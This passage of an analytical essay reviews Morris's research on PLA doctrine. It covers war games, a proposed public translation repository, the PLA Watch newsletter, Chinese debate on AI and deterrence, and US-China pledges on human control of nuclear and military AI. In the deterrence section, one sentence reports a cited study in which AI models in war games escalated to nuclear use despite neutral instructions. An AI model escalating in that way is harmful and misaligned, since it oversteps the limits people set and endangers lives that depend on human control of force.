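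In the reef crisis, an American planner could learn from a procurement request that China wanted software to find the destroyer, but not whether PLA officers learn to warn such a ship, block it or disable it, or who has to approve the choice. The planner might find that in an up-to-date doctrinal text. Morris cautions, however, that such texts are "guideposts, not predictors". Leaders can depart from doctrine, and a real crisis may look nothing like the one the doctrine was written for.

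### Playing China in war games

Morris has taken part in dozens of unclassified war games at RAND and elsewhere. In several he played on the red team, which acts for China. Some of his teammates wanted to escalate sharply early in the conflict, by attacking Japanese or Philippine civilians or even launching a preemptive nuclear strike on American targets. Morris thought this contradicted China's past conduct and its doctrinal texts, which describe a more calculated and defensive approach to escalation. He concluded that the players were mirror-imaging, or doing what Americans might do in China's position.

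These are recollections from an experienced participant, without a count of games or players, and they do not quite fit his explanation. Few American planners would propose opening a war by bombing civilians, so the players may have imagined a reckless China instead. That would be closer to another danger Morris raises, that the US government assumes the worst about Chinese intentions because it lacks information.

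The games are also poor evidence that the field needs newer texts. If the existing texts contradict what the players did, the players had either not read them or ignored them. Teaching red teams the available books would be a simpler remedy. Morris partly accepts this, writing that a deeper reading of existing sources might also help.

Morris gives two examples from outside the games. In October 2021 the *Financial Times* reported that China had tested a nuclear-capable weapon that circled the globe before descending toward its target. Such a weapon can approach from unexpected directions and leave little time for warning, and the test's sophistication surprised American intelligence officials. The second example is the speed of China's nuclear buildup, which has led to a debate over whether its nuclear strategy has changed. Morris argues that better access to Chinese texts might have made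 China's reasons easier to understand, but not that it would have let Washington foresee either development.

Morris considers American secret intelligence on China strong and agrees that it fills some of the gaps. But from his time at RAND and the Pentagon, he warns that analysts can overvalue classified material, which can then act as "blinders" when they study how China thinks about war and escalation. Intercepted messages or satellite images may show what a unit is doing this week but not the ideas behind it. Morris gives no example and says that most real cases are classified. He concedes that people with security clearances can best judge whether he is right.

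### A public translation service

Morris sees almost no way for foreigners to change what the PLA publishes, so his proposal concerns access to existing publications. For decades the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ran the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which translated foreign newspapers, broadcasts and speeches. Scholars and journalists could buy many of its reports, and research libraries kept them. The service gave China specialists nearly immediate translations of material that was otherwise hard to get.

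Public access shrank after September 11, 2001, as the service turned toward intelligence work for the government. In 2013 the CIA ended the subscription service that gave universities and libraries the translations. Three years later it moved what remained into its digital directorate as the Open Source Enterprise, which is largely closed to people outside the government.

Morris wants Congress to move this work to the Library of Congress, as a "National Foreign Information Repository". The library already manages large digital archives, has ties to universities and is politically neutral. The repository would be open to approved public universities, nonprofit organizations and established think tanks. That list omits some of the people Morris mentions in his case for the service, including journalists, independent researchers and foreign partners who cannot afford commercial databases.

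Morris answers several objections. If the CIA does not want to give up the service, he argues, Congress could require it to do so in an intelligence or defense authorization act. The government closed the old public service partly because of its cost and because commercial alternatives existed. Morris replies that companies translate what sells and may overlook obscure PLA journals or provincial defense publications. His answer on cost is weak, because he calls the new service relatively cheap but gives no figure and does not address the risk that a future Congress would cut its budget.

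To address copyright, Morris suggests that the library could offer translated excerpts and summaries, or negotiate licenses, without republishing whole works. Speeches, regulations and official announcements are among the most useful sources, and they often raise fewer copyright problems than private publications.

The strongest objection is that AI can now translate Chinese military writing at very little cost. Morris answers that translation is only part of the work, because someone still has to judge whether an author or journal is authoritative, distinguish official doctrine from speculation, and translate key terms consistently. The Georgetown study offers some support for this. It used one of OpenAI's smaller models to translate all 9,000 requests, a job that would once have taken a staff of translators, but the researchers checked the Chinese originals themselves for the requests they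 analyzed.

Besides providing translations, the library could preserve documents, as that study shows. Probasco and colleagues quote from the requests without citing individual documents, because the requests are offline and sensitive, and ask readers with questions to contact them. A public collection could have saved copies while the requests were still online, so that other researchers could check the quotations.

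## The PLA Watch newsletter and remarks on military AI

Morris also reports on the Chinese military in PLA Watch, the newsletter he started with Jie Gao, a research associate at the Center for China Analysis. In the first issue, for January 2025, Morris and Gao described it as a monthly based on primary sources in Chinese. Its five sections covered news, strategy, modernization, abstracts of papers by PLA scholars, and recent Western research. It had nearly 1,800 subscribers by September 2025, according to Morris and Gao. In February 2026 the center folded it into a broader Substack page (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026). By then it came out about every two weeks, with a few news items in place of the five sections.

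Most items have two parts. The first reports what happened or what Chinese sources say, and the second, headed "CCA Analysis" after the center's initials, gives the authors' judgment. In March 2026, for example, the names of three defense scientists disappeared from the Chinese Academy of Engineering's public roster. Two days later, another academy's website dropped the profile of Yang Wei, chief designer of the J-20 stealth fighter. *PLA Watch #18* (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026) reported the missing names and then argued that a broad or lengthy crackdown could deprive China of the expertise its weapons programs need. Individual items are unsigned, so the judgments belong to the team.

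Some items cover subjects from Morris's earlier career. The same issue contrasts China's joint patrols with Vietnam in the Gulf of Tonkin, where the operating rules are fairly clear, with its pressure on Philippine vessels in more contested waters. In a September 2025 item, Morris and Gao compared the US and Chinese accounts of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's first video call with China's defense minister, Dong Jun, on September 9. They found nothing new in the Chinese account. In the American one they noticed an opening assurance that Washington sought neither conflict nor regime change, and the term "Asia-Pacific", although the Defense Department had used "Indo-Pacific" since May 2018. One word in one readout is slight evidence of a policy change, and they wrote only that Hegseth appeared to be moving away from "Indo-Pacific".

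### AI and deterrence

The January 2025 issue includes an item on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability. Chinese military analysts were discussing AGI more after OpenAI announced its o3 model, and Morris and Gao summarized two articles on how advanced AI might affect deterrence.

The first article, in the newspaper *PLA Daily*, asked whether AGI could be the "ultimate deterrent". It expressed doubt, describing deterrence as a matter of human judgment. If one country moves missile launchers out of their bases as a warning, the other country's leader can wait a day, ask what the move means and offer a way out. An AGI that decides in seconds, has no empathy and reasons rigidly would leave less room for such bargaining, and weapons under its control might mistake the warning for an attack. The article also cited a Cornell University study in which AI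 models in war games escalated to nuclear use even when programmed to act neutrally.

The second article, by researchers with PLA ties, was more hopeful and drew on Western scholars of deterrence. The researchers expected AI to give leaders a better picture of events, transmit signals more clearly and speed up decisions. In the example of the launchers, software that combined satellite images with radio traffic might show that the crews were not preparing to fire. But the researchers also warned that machine-learning models are opaque, that each side might struggle to judge what the other's AI could do, and that AI-enhanced weapons could favor whoever struck first. They called for new arms control mechanisms and for bringing AI into existing ones.

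Morris and Gao concluded that the PLA was already using AI at the tactical and operational levels, but that its value for deterrence remained contested. Two articles are limited evidence of a debate across the PLA, and they address somewhat different questions. The *PLA Daily* article objected to leaving decisions to AGI, while the second article mainly valued AI as an aid to deterrence, and an officer could consistently hold both views.

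The item adds to RAND's 2026 review of PLA publications, which found little about the risk that AI could escalate a conflict. *PLA Daily* published at least one article on that risk during the period the review covered.

The abstracts in the early issues show what PLA engineers were working on in the meantime. One from January 2025, by six researchers mainly from the National University of Defense Technology, describes how to build a large AI model that would help joint commanders assess a battle in real time and plan operations. Another, from September 2025, reports that software identified ships with 90.2 percent accuracy at 73 frames per second. Morris and Gao printed both abstracts without comment.

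### China's criticism of American battlefield AI

On March 11, 2026, China's defense ministry answered a question about reported tension between the Pentagon and American technology companies over military access to AI, and about reports that US forces had used AI tools in operations related to Venezuela and Iran. The ministry cautioned against using AI in battlefield decisions involving lethal force and warned that relying on it too much could weaken accountability and ethics in war. It wanted AI to stay under human control and governments to coordinate more on rules.

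Morris and colleagues compared this statement with recent PLA writing on intelligentized, or AI-centered, warfare. They found several articles that treated AI as a core part of military operations, especially for following a battle in real time. Some linked AI to a faster OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which would let Chinese commanders act before the enemy. The team thought US operations in Iran had probably increased the PLA's interest.

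PLA authors also insisted on human control over these systems. Some warned of a "Tacitus Trap", in which repeated errors or a lack of transparency would destroy trust in AI-assisted decisions and undermine the commander's authority. Yet PLA authors in the same body of writing called for more autonomy and deeper use of AI in operations.

The team called Beijing's criticism "ultimately hypocritical" because the PLA is developing its own AI-enabled capabilities and will almost certainly use them. The item's evidence does not fully support the charge. The ministry had warned about lethal decisions, and a government can consistently do that while using AI to find ships or process data. The charge needs some sign that the PLA intends to take people out of decisions to kill, and the item offers none.

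Such a sign may still appear. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) wrote that *PLA Daily* had for years been making a promise it might no longer be able to keep. It is easier to accept the team's final point that the United States and China are both trying to work out where machine autonomy should end and human judgment begin.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

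In November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in San Francisco and agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Such talks could lead to limits on AI in the command of nuclear weapons, according to a *New Scientist* article, *Bilateral discussion on use of artificial intelligence could lead to restriction*. Morris told a reporter that such limits were "pretty low-hanging fruit". He reasoned that both countries agreed that nuclear weapons should not be used and should be managed responsibly. He thought they could also agree that keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person takes part in the decision, is important for managing nuclear escalation.

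The quotation is too short to show how much a human must do to count as being in the loop, how either country would verify the other's compliance, or whether Morris would apply the same rule to conventional weapons. It also does not show how soon he expected an agreement or how much he thought one would achieve.

Others shared this view. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) quoted Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, who also spoke of "low-hanging fruit". Wang thought even "the craziest dictator" could probably agree not to let AI control nuclear weapons. The Pentagon had already committed to human control in October 2022, and Chinese experts seemed in no hurry to automate China's nuclear forces.

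The San Francisco summit produced no agreement on nuclear weapons. The leaders agreed only to hold government talks on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called this a "modest deliverable" and found the Chinese statement vaguer than the American one. Officials held the first talks in Geneva in May 2024. They are not believed to have discussed decisions about nuclear weapons, according to VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*.

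The agreement came a year after Morris's remark. On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House, as quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. They also called for care in developing military AI. It was the first time China had made such a statement, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). Morris was right that the two governments could agree on the principle. But if the principle was as uncontroversial as he thought, the year's delay suggests that something else held up the agreement, perhaps the wider relationship.

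### The AI dialogue of 2026

Xi and Donald Trump agreed to open a government dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Morris had written a short signed note about the coming summit for the Center for China Analysis (2026), but it was about Taiwan. He suggested that Trump could ease tension by saying publicly that the United States "opposes Taiwan independence", as Beijing wanted, but warned that this could alarm Taiwan and meet resistance in Congress.

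Few details of the US-China dialogue on AI were public by September, when a veteran American diplomat wrote about it in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. The diplomat recalled that earlier efforts had turned into airings of grievances or broken down over unrelated disputes. China's commerce ministry announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the first session took place that month during trade talks in the United States. The dialogue therefore began among trade negotiators, outside military channels such as the Crisis Communications Working Group.

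During Xi's visit to Washington later in September, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue", in texts quoted by *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House had said that both sides agreed to use Trump's term, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

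Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the incident channel to let the United States and China promptly warn each other of serious incidents involving their AI models. By mid-November, public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

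Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent announced the agreement the next day. The agreement goes well beyond nuclear weapons, but Bessent described its scope in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that use AI, which would cover a drone choosing a single target. He then said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human, which might still let the drone choose its target alone. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

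It is unclear whether the dialogue's November round took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How much such pledges are worth

The 2024 statement is not binding, and the Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi’s Statement on AI and Nuclear* (2024) warned that a formal agreement might never follow. The statement is also hard to verify, because a satellite that can photograph a missile silo cannot show what software a commander consults. Sun, one of the Tsinghua authors, added that both countries keep their nuclear systems secret and have little strategic trust in each other.

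Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that AI can influence a nuclear decision long before anyone decides to launch. Suppose an AI model misclassifies satellite images as showing an enemy fueling its missiles. Analysts under pressure trust the result and pass it on, and a president who does not know that AI was involved orders a strike. A human has made the decision, as the 2024 statement requires, but it was based on an AI error. The risk extends well beyond the nuclear command system because ordinary sensors and intelligence networks also feed information into that system.

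Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command system. That supports Morris's view that agreement would be easy, but it also makes the promise less valuable, since neither country gave up anything it was known to be planning.

Shanahan still considered the statement an important beginning. He argued that even a suspicion that a country was reducing human control over its nuclear weapons could be destabilizing, so governments need to manage perceptions as well as the technology. A public commitment can help with that, but only if the other side believes it.

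Sun proposed building on the statement before attempting more ambitious military cooperation. China and the United States could ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, and then consider extending it to other strategic weapons. Sun thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic. Instead, the two countries could examine each step in deploying a nuclear weapon and deciding to use it, identify the risks, and agree on where AI must not be used. Retired officers and scholars could start this work in unofficial track two dialogues.
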